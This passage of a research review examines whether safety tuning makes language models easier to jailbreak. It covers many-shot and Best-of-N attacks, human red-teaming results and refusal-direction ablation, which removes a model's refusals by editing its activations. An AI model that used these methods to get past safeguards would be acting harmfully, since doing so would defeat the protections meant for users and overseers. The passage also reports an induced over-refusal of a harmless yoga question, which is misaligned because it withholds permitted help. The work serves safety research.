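Measuring how good the answers are, as well as whether they arrive, takes some pressure off the ceiling. The score that Souly and colleagues propose is

$$\text{score}=(1-\text{refused})\times\frac{\text{specific}+\text{convincing}}{2},$$

where a language model acting as judge rates how specific and how convincing the answer is, and each rating is rescaled to run from 0 to 1. A refusal scores 0, and so does a reply about paper aeroplanes that never gets round to a fold. The details of the judge's instructions matter here too. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* reproduces a version that tells the judge to err towards higher scores, which would push a helpful-only model back up towards the ceiling. (*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) is a recent paper on how researchers measure attack success.)

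When responses receive graded scores, an attack can lower an untuned model's score. Souly and colleagues ran two experiments to isolate how jailbreaks affect a model's abilities, and in both, jailbreak-style rewrites of the prompts made the model markedly worse at responding. A model without safety tuning has no refusal to bypass, so a cipher or an obscure language only makes the question harder to read. *Jailbreak-Tuning* (2025) found a related pattern, in which attacks using ciphers and low-resource languages often scored much lower on answer quality than their refusal rates would suggest. It adds that such attacks may become more dangerous as models get better at those encodings and languages.

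The strong form can therefore be true of one attack even if tuning did not make the model as a whole more exploitable. Suppose a cipher lowers a helpful-only model's score from 0.8 to 0.4, while a tuned model, through some quirk of its training, scores 0.5 under the same cipher. The strong form is then true of the cipher, but an attacker would have no reason to use the cipher on the helpful-only model, because the plain request scores 0.8. To show that tuning made a whole model more exploitable, one has to compare the models under the best attack available on each, counting the plain request as an option.

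If questions have known answers, no judge is needed to rate the quality of the responses. In *The Jailbreak Tax*, Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) made models refuse harmless subjects, mainly school mathematics and multiple-choice biology, and then jailbroke them. Llama 3.1 70B (a Meta model) refused 99.6% of the maths problems when instructed not to answer, and 95.5% after fine-tuning on refusals. The original model is a good control. It has had general safety training, but it follows instructions and doesn't refuse maths, so for maths it is a helpful-only model.

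Their measure, the jailbreak tax, is the share of the original model's accuracy that is missing from the jailbroken answers:

$$\text{tax}=\frac{\text{original accuracy}-\text{jailbroken accuracy}}{\text{original accuracy}}.$$

The jailbreak tax is the share of the original model's accuracy that is lost after a jailbreak, counting only replies that get past the refusal. If the original model solves 90% of problems and the jailbroken one solves 45% of those it attempts, the tax is 50%. Every attack that Nikolić and colleagues tried got past the model's refusals to answer maths questions, but the tax varied widely. Filling the prompt with examples of compliance reduced accuracy very little, whereas attacks in which another language model rewrites the prompt reduced it by up to 92%.

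The low-tax attacks brought the tuned model back to about the accuracy it had before it learned to refuse, which suggests that the tuning had hidden the ability and left it largely intact. The missing-coverage explanation predicts this return towards untuned behaviour. The high-tax attacks are harder to interpret because the formula compares an attacked model with an unattacked one, and an attack that garbles the question would lower the accuracy of any model, tuned or not. Nikolić and colleagues dealt with a similar difficulty when they reworded maths problems to sound dangerous. They also rewrote each problem with unicorns and other harmless oddities, and kept the problem only if the model could still solve that version.

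Newer models may lose less accuracy when jailbroken. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026), which includes multiple-choice tests, concludes that frontier models remain capable after a jailbreak. If jailbreaks no longer reduce accuracy much, answer quality will distinguish tuned from untuned models less well than before, and researchers will need requests that are hard even for the untuned model.

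### A barrier that appears with tuning

*Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, 2026) compared a base model with its tuned version, using an attack that randomly changes a request until the model gives a harmful answer. *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (2024) had introduced this kind of attack using changes to the text itself. For the base comparison, Biroli instead added random noise to the numerical vectors that represent the words inside the model. This requires access to the model's internals and isn't ordinary rewording, but in a separate test on a smaller tuned model, text changes followed the same general pattern.

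Biroli treats a harmful answer as something that has to get over a barrier. In simplified notation, the chance that one answer is harmful is

$$p=\min\left(1,\;e^{-h-x/T}\right).$$

The fixed barrier $h$ belongs to the request and stays the same whatever noise the attacker adds. The extra barrier $x$ depends on the particular noise, and $T$ is the temperature, a setting that controls how random the model's output is. For each request, $x$ follows an exponential distribution with some average height $m$. An attacker who keeps trying new noise is in effect looking for a draw in which $x$ happens to be low. Averaged over the noise, the two barriers act like a single one of height

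$$E=h+\log\left(1+\frac{m}{T}\right),$$

and each try succeeds with probability $e^{-E}$.

$h$ and $m$ vary from request to request, so Biroli describes a model with five numbers: the average and spread of $h$, the average and spread of the logarithm of $1/m$, and the correlation between them. The table gives the averages for Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba, before and after tuning, at the same noise strength and $T=1$. The values for $m$ and the success rates follow from Biroli's fitted averages.

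| Quantity | Base model | Tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed barrier $h$ | 0.56 | 2.14 |
| Typical average height $m$ of the extra barrier | 0.13 | 8.1 |
| Combined barrier $E$ | 0.72 | 4.40 |
| Success per try at that combined barrier | 49% | 1.2% |

The base model has almost no barrier, and an attacker gets a harmful answer on about every second try. With the tuned model, an attacker needs about 56 tries for an even chance of getting a harmful answer to a typical request. Under this attack, the strong form of the claim that jailbreaks exploit weaknesses made by safety tuning therefore fails by a wide margin. Tuning also increases the spread of the fixed barrier across requests about fivefold, so some requests are much better protected than others.

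The result is limited because the base model faced only 100 requests and a single, lenient automated judge scored its answers. In a blind human check of 500 answers from the smaller tuned model, only 14% of the answers this judge had flagged were really harmful, compared with 79% for a stricter judge. Biroli rescored the tuned Qwen models with the stricter judge, which lowered the 7B model's typical success rate to about 0.2% per try, but the base model's 49% still comes from the lenient judge. The stricter judge misses many harmful answers, so the tuned model's true rate could be a few times higher than 0.2%. Even then, the base model would have the lower true rate only if no more than one or two in a hundred of its flagged answers were harmful. That seems unlikely, though nobody has checked those answers by hand.

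The size of the barrier also depends on the attack. On the smaller tuned model, doubling the noise strength from its weakest setting raised the median success rate from 0.1% to 4.5%. Each number in the table therefore measures one model under one attack and can't serve as a general safety rating.

The tuned Qwen model learned to follow instructions as well as to refuse, and Biroli had no helpful-only version to separate the two effects. The missing control probably matters less than usual here, because learning to follow instructions should, if anything, make harmful answers easier to get. The new barrier therefore most likely comes from the refusal training.

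The table is also relevant to the weak form. Nearly any noise works on the base model, so it hardly matters which noise the attacker draws. After tuning, it matters a great deal, and the attacker benefits from searching. In that sense, tuning created the differences between draws that the search exploits.

But the search may still exploit something that existed before safety tuning. Biroli trained a probe to predict, from the model's activations at the end of the request, which noise would succeed. It explained 70% of the variation in the tuned 7B model and 40% in the base model, where randomness in the measurements limited any probe to about 61%. In the smaller tuned model, Biroli also adjusted the noise to shift this signal by about one standard deviation. Shifting it one way raised the success rate from 5.6% to 16.4%, and shifting it the other way lowered the rate to 2.2%, while random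 adjustments had almost no effect. The signal therefore has a causal role in the tuned model, and a probe can detect something like it in the base model. However, Biroli fitted a separate probe to each model, so it is unclear whether the probes detect the same feature.

### Human attackers

An attack designed in advance can miss weaknesses that a person would find by adapting to the model. In *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) paid 324 crowdworkers to red-team Anthropic's early models, which meant trying to provoke harmful replies in conversation. The models are now old, but the experiment's design is still unusually good for this question. Workers talked to randomly assigned models without knowing which kind they had, and the control was a plain language model with one example conversation in its prompt to make it behave like a chat partner.

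The study compared this control with three safety measures, using models of 2.7, 13 and 52 billion parameters. The first was a longer prompt containing 14 examples of helpful and harmless conversation. The second, rejection sampling, generated 16 replies and showed the worker only the two that a separate scoring model rated least harmful. The third, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), trained the model itself to produce replies that the same scoring model rated well. Workers made 38,961 attacks and rated their success in each from 0 to 4, while the scoring model rated each reply for harmlessness.

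Prompting with example conversations gave no clear protection. Rejection sampling made the models hardest to attack at any size, although Ganguli and colleagues note that those models tended to stay harmless by being evasive. RLHF models became harder to attack as they grew, according to the harmlessness scores, and the largest matched rejection sampling. The plain model showed no such trend. Overall, this is the reverse of what the strong form predicts, with one small exception at 52 billion parameters, where the plain model appeared slightly less harmful than the one prompted with 14 examples.

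The harmlessness scores are biased in favor of the RLHF models, because Ganguli and colleagues evaluated them with the same score that the models were trained to maximize. The workers' own ratings don't have this problem, and they showed no clear trend with size for any kind of model. But those ratings are noisy. When three reviewers reread a sample of the conversations, they agreed only modestly with the original worker about what counted as success, with a kappa of 0.32 (where 1 is perfect agreement) on the full scale and 0.49 for a simple yes or no.

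A further limit, more important for the two explanations, is that the scoring model had learned from earlier attacks by the same kind of crowdworker in the same interface. The safety training therefore covered the style of attack that the experiment measured, which is where one would expect tuning to appear most effective. In informal testing, Ganguli and colleagues also found that they could attack the RLHF model by asking it to play a malevolent character, but the crowdworkers' dataset doesn't contain attacks of this kind. The experiment shows that tuning helped against familiar attacks, but it didn't test unfamiliar ones.

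### Tuning moves the line but doesn't flatten it

Many-shot jailbreaking makes it possible to watch an attack grow stronger in small steps, as the attacker adds more examples of compliance to the prompt. With five examples the attack failed completely on Claude 2.0, an Anthropic model from 2023, and with 256 it worked consistently. Anil and colleagues tracked the probability that a model assigns to a particular harmful answer, which they could measure even when the model almost never gave it. For $n$ examples they found

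$$-\mathbb{E}[\log P(\text{harmful answer})]=C\,n^{-s}+K.$$

A larger $C$ makes the harmful answer less likely at the start, and a larger $s$ makes its likelihood rise faster as examples are added. When $K$ is zero, the relationship is a straight line on logarithmic axes, with $C$ setting its height and $s$ its slope. *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (2025) reproduced the relationship on a newer open model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct.

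Anil and colleagues tracked the line during ordinary tuning, both on example answers and with reinforcement learning. Tuning mainly raised the line, making a harmful answer less likely with few examples, but did not reduce its slope. An attacker therefore needs a longer prompt against the tuned model, but a long enough prompt still works. With invented numbers, if tuning doubles $C$ while $s$ stays at 0.5 and $K$ at zero, the attacker needs four times as many examples to reach the same probability.

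These lines show what the strong form would look like for this attack. The tuned model starts out higher, so its line would have to fall more steeply and cross the untuned one, and beyond the crossing the tuned model would be the more vulnerable. With $K=0$, the crossing comes at

$$n^{*}=\left(\frac{C_{\text{tuned}}}{C_{\text{untuned}}}\right)^{1/(s_{\text{tuned}}-s_{\text{untuned}})}.$$

Even a small change in slope can matter. If tuning doubled $C$ and raised the slope from 0.5 to only 0.6, the lines would cross at 1,024 examples, which fits in a long prompt. Wolf and colleagues conjecture that tuning makes bad behaviour easier to tell apart from good, and so easier to elicit with examples. If they are right, tuning should steepen the slope.

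The evidence doesn't show a prompt length at which the tuned model becomes less safe than the untuned one, but it isn't tight enough to exclude one. For ordinary tuning, Anil and colleagues report only that the slope did not decrease, so it may have increased. They also compared snapshots taken during tuning, the earliest a tenth of the way through, and the tuning taught helpfulness and harmlessness together. Their result for training aimed specifically at the attack is more exact. Starting from a model that had had none of this training, they trained it on safe replies to prompts with up to ten harmful examples and found the slope largely unaffected. With the slope unchanged, the trained model remains safer at every length.

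Those experiments also count against the simple claim that jailbreaks only exploit inputs safety tuning did not cover, because the model was trained on many-shot attacks and still gave way to longer ones. An attack with thirty examples could still count as uncovered when the training data stops at ten. But Anil and colleagues found the same kind of line on tasks unrelated to safety, including trivia and logic questions, and suggest that the attack relies on a model's general ability to pick up a pattern from its prompt. That ability comes largely from pretraining, which makes the line's slope look more like an inherited weakness, while the safety data affects its height.

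Coverage seems to affect the height in another way. When Anil and colleagues relabelled the speakers in the fake dialogue, or translated the labels, the slope hardly changed but the attack seemed to become more effective. They suggest that the altered format lay outside the tuning data. The topics of the examples also mattered. Examples drawn only from discrimination did not get the model to answer questions about deception, but examples from every category except deception worked about as well as examples of deception.

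Other kinds of training may be better at changing the slope. In a LessWrong discussion of *best of n jailbreaking*, a commenter pointed out that circuit breaking, a defence that trains a model's internal activations to break down when it starts producing harmful text, changed the slope a little under random-change attacks. *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* had found similar slopes but very different heights across many models. However, Biroli disputes that random-change attacks follow a straight line, and finds that the slope steepens as the number of tries grows. Extending a line fitted to a small number of tries could therefore give a badly wrong prediction of where two models will cross.

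### Whether any comparison shows the strong form

None of these studies shows the strong form for a whole model. The closest result comes from one condition of an experiment in *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (Carlini, Nasr and colleagues, 2023). The experiment used two automated search methods to find text that would make a model produce specific toxic words. These attacks often succeeded far less than 100% of the time on untuned models. The researchers attacked LLaMA, an early Meta model with no explicit safety training, and Vicuna, a version of LLaMA fine-tuned for chat and, according to the paper, to avoid toxic output. They placed the text either before or after the user's question.

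When the stronger method placed its text before the question, it succeeded 6% of the time on Vicuna and 2% on LLaMA. When it placed the text after the question, it succeeded 8% of the time on Vicuna and 61% on LLaMA. The weaker method succeeded less often on Vicuna than on LLaMA in both positions. Vicuna was therefore more vulnerable only when the stronger method put its text first, and an attacker who could choose the position would clearly do better against LLaMA. Comparing these two models also doesn't isolate the effect of safety tuning, because Vicuna was trained to follow instructions too, and that alone could help an attacker whose text is far from the reply.

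A tuned model that resists an attack may be robust, or the search for a successful input may just be weak. Carlini and colleagues checked their search methods on test cases in which a successful input was guaranteed to exist, and the stronger method found one only 11% of the time, the weaker one 3%. When they attacked models that read images, where searching is much easier, they succeeded every time. They could then compare how far they had to alter the image, which can differ between models even when every attack succeeds. The average distortion was 2.51 for an instruction-tuned version of one model and 2.71 for a version trained with human feedback, with spreads of 1.45 and 2.12. Any difference tuning made there was too small to see.

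Researchers can run a cleaner test by making a matched helpful-only control. They would remove the safety examples from every stage of Tülu 3, the recipe that Chang and colleagues used, and change nothing else. Both models should start from the same base model, because models from different pretraining runs are vulnerable to different jailbreaks. The requests should be difficult enough that the control gives a good answer only about half the time, which leaves the tuned model room to do worse. The attacker should search against each model separately, with the same number of tries on each, since an attack developed only on the tuned model will suit that model's faults.

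## Whether refusal is inherited from pretraining or built by tuning

A matched control would show how safety tuning changes an attack's success rate, but not what it changes inside the model. The weak form of tuning-induced exploitability depends on whether tuning built the refusal mechanism or only strengthened one the base model already had.

### Finding the refusal direction

Researchers look for the mechanism in a model's activations, the long lists of numbers it computes as it processes each piece of text. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, worked out the usual method on 13 open chat models with between 1.8 and 72 billion parameters. They ran each model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, and recorded the activations after the end of the instruction, where the model is about to reply. They then averaged the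 activations for each group and subtracted one average from the other:

$$\mathbf{r}=\frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{t\in H}\mathbf{x}(t)-\frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{t\in B}\mathbf{x}(t).$$

Here $H$ is the set of harmful prompts, $B$ is the set of harmless ones and $\mathbf{x}(t)$ is the activation for prompt $t$. The prompts in each set cover many topics, so averaging should remove most of what is specific to any one prompt and leave in $\mathbf{r}$ what the harmful prompts share and the harmless ones lack. Each combination of a layer and a position after the instruction gives a different version of $\mathbf{r}$. Arditi and colleagues tested every version on another 32 prompts of each kind and kept the one that best controlled refusal while changing little else.

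To remove the direction, they rescaled $\mathbf{r}$ to length 1, written $\hat{\mathbf{r}}$, and subtracted from every activation the part that lies along it:

$$\mathbf{x}'=\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{r}}\hat{\mathbf{r}}^{\top}\mathbf{x}.$$

They did this at every layer and every position, so the model could no longer represent the direction at all. This is directional ablation. To add the direction, they worked only at the layer where they had found it:

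$$\mathbf{x}'=\mathbf{x}+\mathbf{r}.$$

Suppose an activation had only two numbers, $(3,4)$, and $\mathbf{r}$ were $(2,0)$. Removing the component along $\mathbf{r}$ would leave $(0,4)$, and adding $\mathbf{r}$ would give $(5,4)$, so both operations change only the first number.

Removing the direction made the models stop refusing. Llama 3 8B Instruct, for example, refused 95% of harmful requests before the removal and 1% after. A separate classifier rated 97% of its replies safe before and 15% after. Adding the direction made models refuse harmless requests. Gemma 7B declined to list the physical benefits of yoga on the grounds that the information could be dangerous.

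The edited Llama model could still write a refusal sentence when asked, so removal did more than block the usual wording of a refusal. After removal, scores on general knowledge and reasoning tests mostly stayed within about a point of the originals, but scores on a test built around common misconceptions fell consistently.

This is good evidence that the direction controls refusal in tuned models, but the experiments don't show that it represents refusal itself, as the name "refusal direction" suggests. Arditi and colleagues acknowledge that it might represent something like "harm" or "danger". A model that could no longer represent danger would presumably stop refusing too.

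### The same direction before tuning

In an appendix, Arditi and colleagues took the refusal direction from four of the chat models and looked for it in the corresponding base models. They measured the cosine between each activation and the direction, which is 1 when the two point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. In the base models, as in the chat models, the cosine was high for harmful prompts and low for harmless ones. They concluded that the representation already exists after pretraining and that safety tuning repurposes it for refusal.

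The word "repurposes" rests on their assumption that base models don't refuse harmful requests. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) found in *Base LLMs refuse too* that base models often do. They tested Qwen 1.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 9B and LLaMA 1 7B, and a chat version of each, with every request formatted as a user's message to an assistant. They counted a reply as a refusal if it began with a stock phrase such as "I cannot". On average, the base models refused 48% of 100 harmful requests and the chat versions refused 90%. Both refused 3% of harmless requests.

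The base models refused 48% of harmful requests but only 3% of harmless ones. A model that declined at random, or apologized because it was confused, would refuse both at about the same rate, so these models already distinguished the two before any tuning. Tuning multiplied the odds of refusing a harmful request by about ten and did not change how often the models refused harmless ones.

The exact refusal rate deserves less weight because, as Kissane and colleagues warn, small edits to the prompt can change a base model's replies a lot, and a search for stock phrases misses refusals worded in other ways. Still, a base model prompted this way refuses often enough to leave room for an attack to increase compliance. Without that room, attacks on untuned models are hard to measure.

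They then tested whether the base and chat models refuse by the same mechanism. They used 32 pairs of instructions to extract a refusal direction from each version, and applied both directions to the base model. Adding either direction made the base models refuse more than 88% of harmful requests, and could make them refuse harmless ones too. In Qwen and Gemma, removing the direction almost eliminated the base model's refusals. So these two models already used the direction before chat tuning, and the tuning seems to have strengthened this existing mechanism.

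### Checking for chatbot text in the pretraining data

The base models in that result may have learned to refuse from ChatGPT's output, which would in a sense be secondhand safety tuning. Qwen 1.5 and Gemma 2 came out after ChatGPT, and web pages since then have included plenty of its refusals. A commenter on the post added that Google had filtered unsafe material out of Gemma 2's pretraining text, and that the pretraining data for Qwen 2, the successor to Qwen 1.5, included synthetic text and instruction data. Qwen 1.5's pretraining data may well have included them too.

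Kissane and colleagues included LLaMA 1 because its web text dates from before November 2022. It still refused about half of the harmful requests, so chatbot text can't fully explain why base models refuse. Its refusals were short and blunt, while those of Vicuna, its chat version, were long and moralizing. Adding the direction taken from the base model often produced what the post calls an incompetent refusal, in which the model says it doesn't understand or can't help.

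The removal test also came out differently. It did not stop the LLaMA 1 base model from refusing, and it worked on Vicuna only with the direction extracted from Vicuna itself. In this pair, tuning appears to have added a mechanism that the base model lacked. Kissane and colleagues are cautious about the cause because LLaMA 1 is also a weaker model that sometimes repeats the instruction, and newer models differ from it in much more than their exposure to ChatGPT.

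Another commenter doubted that any of these were pure base models and suggested testing Pythia, whose training data is public. One of the researchers found that Pythia 12B refused 13% of harmful requests, although much of its output was nonsense. Pythia refused 100% when the prompt began with the description of a helpful and polite assistant that Vicuna normally receives.

Two sentences of scene-setting therefore raised refusals more than tuning had in the other three models. Many of Pythia's refusals were of the incompetent kind, and there is no matching figure for harmless requests, so the 100% could partly reflect a tendency to decline any request. But the result suggests that untuned refusal comes from predicting how a character would respond. A base model continues the text it is given, and in human writing a polite assistant who receives a vile instruction often refuses. As a reply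 to the post pointed out, the same model would probably refuse less if the character were a henchman.

A base model's refusals depend on which character the prompt sets up. This makes them a poor safeguard, because the person who writes the prompt chooses the character. Tuning may make the refusing assistant the default, whatever the prompt looks like. If so, a role-play jailbreak that brings out another character would partly undo the tuning and make the model's refusals depend on the prompt again, as they did after pretraining.

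### Evidence that tuning builds the refusal decision

In a more recent study, *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. He worked mainly with OLMo-3 7B, whose developer, Ai2, also publishes copies saved at many points in its training. He extracted a difference of means from the base model and another from the tuned model, both at the last position before the reply. The cosine between them was 0.155, an angle of about 81 degrees.

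In a space with thousands of dimensions, two directions picked at random are almost exactly perpendicular, with a typical cosine of 0.012 here. Directions picked to match how the model's activations vary are closer together, but 95% of their cosines are below 0.070. The base model's direction is therefore related to the tuned model's, but weakly. Noise doesn't explain the low cosine between them, because directions computed from separate halves of the 800 prompts agreed almost perfectly.

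Reblitz-Richardson also checked whether the tuned model's direction was emerging gradually towards the end of pretraining. Across 13 saved copies from the last stage, the cosine between the base model's own direction and its final form rose from 0.93 to 1. Its cosine with the tuned model's direction stayed between 0.139 and 0.155, so more pretraining did not bring the two closer.

Moral knowledge behaved quite differently from refusal. He used three collections of morally loaded and neutral text to build a small set of directions that represent moral content. A probe could read moral content from the activations with 100% accuracy in all 25 copies he examined, from early pretraining to the end of tuning. The paper contrasts the 0.155 for refusal with 0.999 for the moral directions, but the 0.999 compares these directions at the end of pretraining with their settled form, before tuning. When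 the base model is compared with the tuned one, as it was for refusal, the moral directions score 0.757. That is still far higher than 0.155, though the gap is smaller than the paper's headline numbers suggest.

Two features of the method weaken the claim that *safety* tuning built the refusal decision. The measurement is taken where the user's message ends and the model's reply begins. A base model has not learned the chat format, so little in its training would have led it to gather information at that point. Some of what tuning adds there could therefore come from learning to hold a conversation. The comparison also lacks a helpful-only version of OLMo-3. If the direction in such a version were already close to the tuned model's, instruction tuning would explain it.

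### Recognizing harm and acting on it

Much of the disagreement disappears when recognizing harm is treated separately from deciding to refuse. The base models in all of these studies distinguish harmful or immoral text from other text, so recognition comes from pretraining. The studies differ in how far the base model also links recognition to refusal.

The measurements were also taken at different positions, which fits this. Arditi and colleagues looked in the base models directly after the request, whereas Reblitz-Richardson looked just before the reply. The measurements he reports from GPT-OSS-20B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, show how much the position can matter. At the end of the request, the directions for harm and refusal were almost identical, with a cosine of 0.977, but the cosine between that harm direction and the refusal direction further on was only 0.16. He points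 out that the first figure is close to a tautology, because the prompts used to find the two directions overlap. For the same reason, a search for a "refusal direction" right after the request may show that the base model has recognized harm but tell us little about whether it is going to refuse.

Simple geometry helps as well. Let $\mathbf{r}_{\text{base}}$ be the difference of means in the base model and $\hat{\mathbf{r}}_{\text{tuned}}$ the tuned model's direction, rescaled to length 1. If the angle between them is $\theta$, the gap between harmful and harmless prompts in the base model, measured along the tuned model's direction, is

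$$\hat{\mathbf{r}}_{\text{tuned}}^{\top}\mathbf{r}_{\text{base}}=\|\mathbf{r}_{\text{base}}\|\cos\theta.$$

The base model's harmful prompts can stand out clearly along the tuned model's direction even when the two models' directions are almost perpendicular. As an invented example, suppose the base model's difference has length 20 and individual prompts vary along the tuned model's direction with a standard deviation of about 1. A cosine of 0.155 then gives a gap of 3.1, or about three standard deviations.

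The geometry probably accounts for less of the discrepancy than the different positions and different models do. Arditi and colleagues found the direction at similar levels in base and chat models. At a cosine of 0.155, the gap would be equally large in both only if the base model's difference vector were about six and a half times as long as the tuned model's, which seems a lot.

The experiments on Qwen and Gemma also show more than recognition, because those base models refused, and removing the chat model's direction stopped them. So in some models pretraining supplies both recognition and a working link to refusal, while in OLMo-3 and LLaMA 1 the link after tuning looks mostly new. It would help to run both tests on one model. For example, researchers could remove OLMo-3's tuned direction from the OLMo-3 base model and see whether any refusals the base model produces go away.

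Reblitz-Richardson also asked what information the tuned model uses when deciding whether to refuse. He took 42 pairs of matched requests and copied part of the model's internal activity from one request in each pair into the other, then measured how much of the difference in response transferred. Copying only the most prominent moral direction in that activity had almost no effect. Copying 16 directions transferred 66% of the difference in the model's moral judgment but only 24% of the difference in refusal. Copying just one direction for harm transferred 33% of the refusal difference. On this evidence, OLMo-3's refusals depend on a fairly narrow cue for harm and only slightly on the model's broader moral knowledge.

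A narrow cue is consistent with both explanations, and the finding is tentative. With only 42 pairs, the confidence interval for the difference between judgment and refusal includes zero, although the pattern appeared again in a second batch of requests. OLMo-3 is also an odd model to study here, because it refused only about 17% of requests at the most harmful level of one test.

An equivalent experiment in Llama 3.1 8B moved refusal (85%) about as much as moral judgment (79%), so its refusals do seem to use broad moral content. Removing the refusal direction lowered the accuracy of Llama's moral judgments from 75% to 60% but made almost no difference in OLMo-3. Tuning evidently doesn't have to produce a narrow, separate mechanism for refusal.

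### Pretraining that shows only under further training

Pretraining can also affect how well refusal lasts, even when models look the same after safety tuning. In *Similar Models Learn Differently*, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) took a partly trained copy of OLMo-2 1B, which had processed about 49 billion tokens (pieces of words), and continued its pretraining in six different ways. Each version got 500 million more tokens, about 1% of the earlier total, from a single kind of source. One got ordinary web text, and another got safety text containing harmful scenarios, unsafe draft answers and critiques of those answers. All six then had the same instruction tuning, including the same refusal examples.

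After that tuning the versions were within about a point of each other on refusal, instruction following and general ability. A developer who tested them would have had no reason to prefer one. Lu and colleagues then trained them further on people's preferences between answers, a common next step that in this case aimed at helpfulness and had nothing to do with safety. They measured how much refusal each version lost:

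$$E=R_{\text{before}}-R_{\text{after}},$$

where $R$ is the share of harmful requests the model refuses. The web version lost 32.2 percentage points on average and the safety version lost 24.0. The gap also appeared when they replaced preference training with reinforcement learning on an arithmetic task. Both versions learned the arithmetic equally well, but the web version lost 16.9 points of refusal and the safety version 6.1.

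In a further experiment, two versions of the model received the same safety text and the same filtered web text in opposite orders. The version that received the safety text last kept more of its refusal through preference training. The table shows, for three sets of harmful requests, how many percentage points each version's refusal rate fell during that training.

| Requests | Safety text last | Safety text first |
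|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 2.6 | 12.7 |
| BeaverTails | 25.2 | 44.2 |
| XSTest (unsafe prompts) | 34.8 | 50.7 |

The protection doesn't seem to come from imitating refusals in the safety text. Another version trained on discussions of how AI models ought to behave, which contained more explicit refusal language, gained no consistent protection. Better recognition of harm doesn't seem to explain it either. The safety version also refused more harmless requests that sounded risky, and a classifier found at most a weak difference in how harmful the two versions' replies were. The late pretraining seems to have made the habit of refusing more durable without improving the model's ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones.

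The effect may not carry over to current large models. When Lu and colleagues gave the same 500 million tokens to a copy that had already processed about 4 trillion, the protection shrank from 9.1 points to about 0.5. A developer might need to increase the amount of safety text in proportion, to 40 billion tokens if it is 1% of 4 trillion. The experiment also used plain harmful requests, so it doesn't show that the more durable version would resist jailbreaks better.

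Even so, the result complicates the choice between inherited and built. Here tuning produced the refusals, pretraining determined how firmly they held, and later tuning for other purposes weakened them. Chang and colleagues had found that the pretraining run strongly affects which jailbreaks work on a model. One possible explanation is that pretraining influences refusal in ways that ordinary tests miss. Some of the weakness in a finished model may also come from training that followed the safety tuning and had no safety purpose.

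### What a direction can't show

Finding a direction in a base model doesn't mean the model uses it. A model trained on enough text about paper aeroplanes will represent that topic somewhere in its activations, even if none of its behaviour depends on that direction. The appendix by Arditi and colleagues has this limitation, because they chose the direction for its effect on the chat model and only measured it in the base models. Adding a direction is a stronger test, but adding enough of it can cause behaviour that the direction wouldn't normally cause. Removing it is more convincing, because the behaviour disappears only if it depended on the direction. The removal results for Qwen and Gemma are therefore stronger evidence than the similar graphs.

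A single direction may also combine several mechanisms. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, extracted directions for 11 kinds of refusal in three tuned models. These included refusing dangerous requests, declining to give professional advice, and saying that a question is incomplete or beyond the model's abilities. In the model they examined most closely, the directions were related but clearly distinct, with cosines typically between 0.4 and 0.6. Yet adding any of them had much the same effect, making the model refuse more of everything, including harmless requests. The refusals differed mainly in style.

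Adding a direction is a poor way to tell mechanisms apart. If 11 different directions each make a model refuse, then a direction from a chat model can make a base model refuse without necessarily being the one the base model itself uses.

The refusal directions differed more clearly when they were removed. When Joad and colleagues removed the direction for safety refusals, those refusals largely stopped, but the models still refused roughly 30% to 50% of the requests that were incomplete, unsupported or addressed to them as if they were human. Removing a direction built from a mixture of all 11 kinds of refusal had a broader effect, reversing 70% to 87% of refusals on a combined set of prompts, depending on the model. Removing the core safety direction reversed no more than 14% on the same set, which is hard to reconcile with the first result and suggests that the figures depend a good deal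 on the choice of test prompts. In either case, removing one direction doesn't remove everything that makes a model refuse.

*A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compared refusals on safety grounds with refusals for lack of knowledge, using 213 sets of closely matched prompts. At the layer where the two kinds of refusal were most alike, their directions had a cosine similarity between 0.70 and 0.79 in all six tuned models. A probe trained to detect safety refusals also detected knowledge refusals with 80% to 86% accuracy, but a probe trained on knowledge refusals detected safety refusals with only 58% to 63% accuracy, not much better than guessing. The incompetent refusals of LLaMA 1 and Pythia may be an example of this overlap.

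Web text presumably includes many people saying they can't help because they don't know how. These examples could teach a base model a general way of declining, which safety tuning could later attach to harmful requests. A chat model's refusal direction would then work in the base model even if the base model had learned little about refusing on principle. Son and colleagues studied only tuned models, so this remains a guess about base models.

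The origin of a mechanism also doesn't determine how easily an attacker can exploit it, since one built entirely by tuning could be more robust than an inherited one. The OLMo-3 results do support the weak form for attackers who can edit a model's activations. Removing the direction cut the model's refusals from 25% to zero while its moral judgments stayed about as accurate as before, so the edit affected something that tuning had largely added. An attacker who can only write prompts can't make that edit, and may get past refusal in another way.

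Removing Vicuna's refusal direction stopped it from refusing, whereas the untuned LLaMA 1 kept refusing when its direction was removed. Under this one intervention, the tuned model was apparently less safe, which fits the strong form. But the count covers only refusals, not whether the answers were useful, and LLaMA 1's answers were often poor. Like the experiment by Carlini and colleagues, this comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of safety tuning. And an attacker who wanted harmful text from LLaMA 1 could try a different direction, or write a prompt in which the character who replies isn't a polite assistant.

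## What jailbreaks change inside the model

Most attackers can change a model's activations only through the text they give it. Researchers can run the model on the same request with and without a jailbreak, and look for where the activations that normally lead to refusal change.

### The recognition test

Models recognize harm and refuse requests in separate steps, and a jailbreak could interfere with either. If an attack works because the input is unfamiliar, the model should fail to recognize the harm, so a harmful question in an odd format would produce much the same activations as a harmless question. If the attack instead works through the link that tuning built between recognition and refusal, the model should recognize the harm but still fail to refuse.

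Even this test is imperfect, because the link between recognizing harm and refusing is also learned from examples. Suppose every safety example is a plain question. The pretraining data mentions paper aeroplanes in all kinds of text, so the model may recognize the topic just as well in a play script. But no safety example taught it to refuse when the request is a script. If the model then recognizes the harm but doesn't refuse, the cause is missing coverage, and adding scripts to the safety data would fix it.

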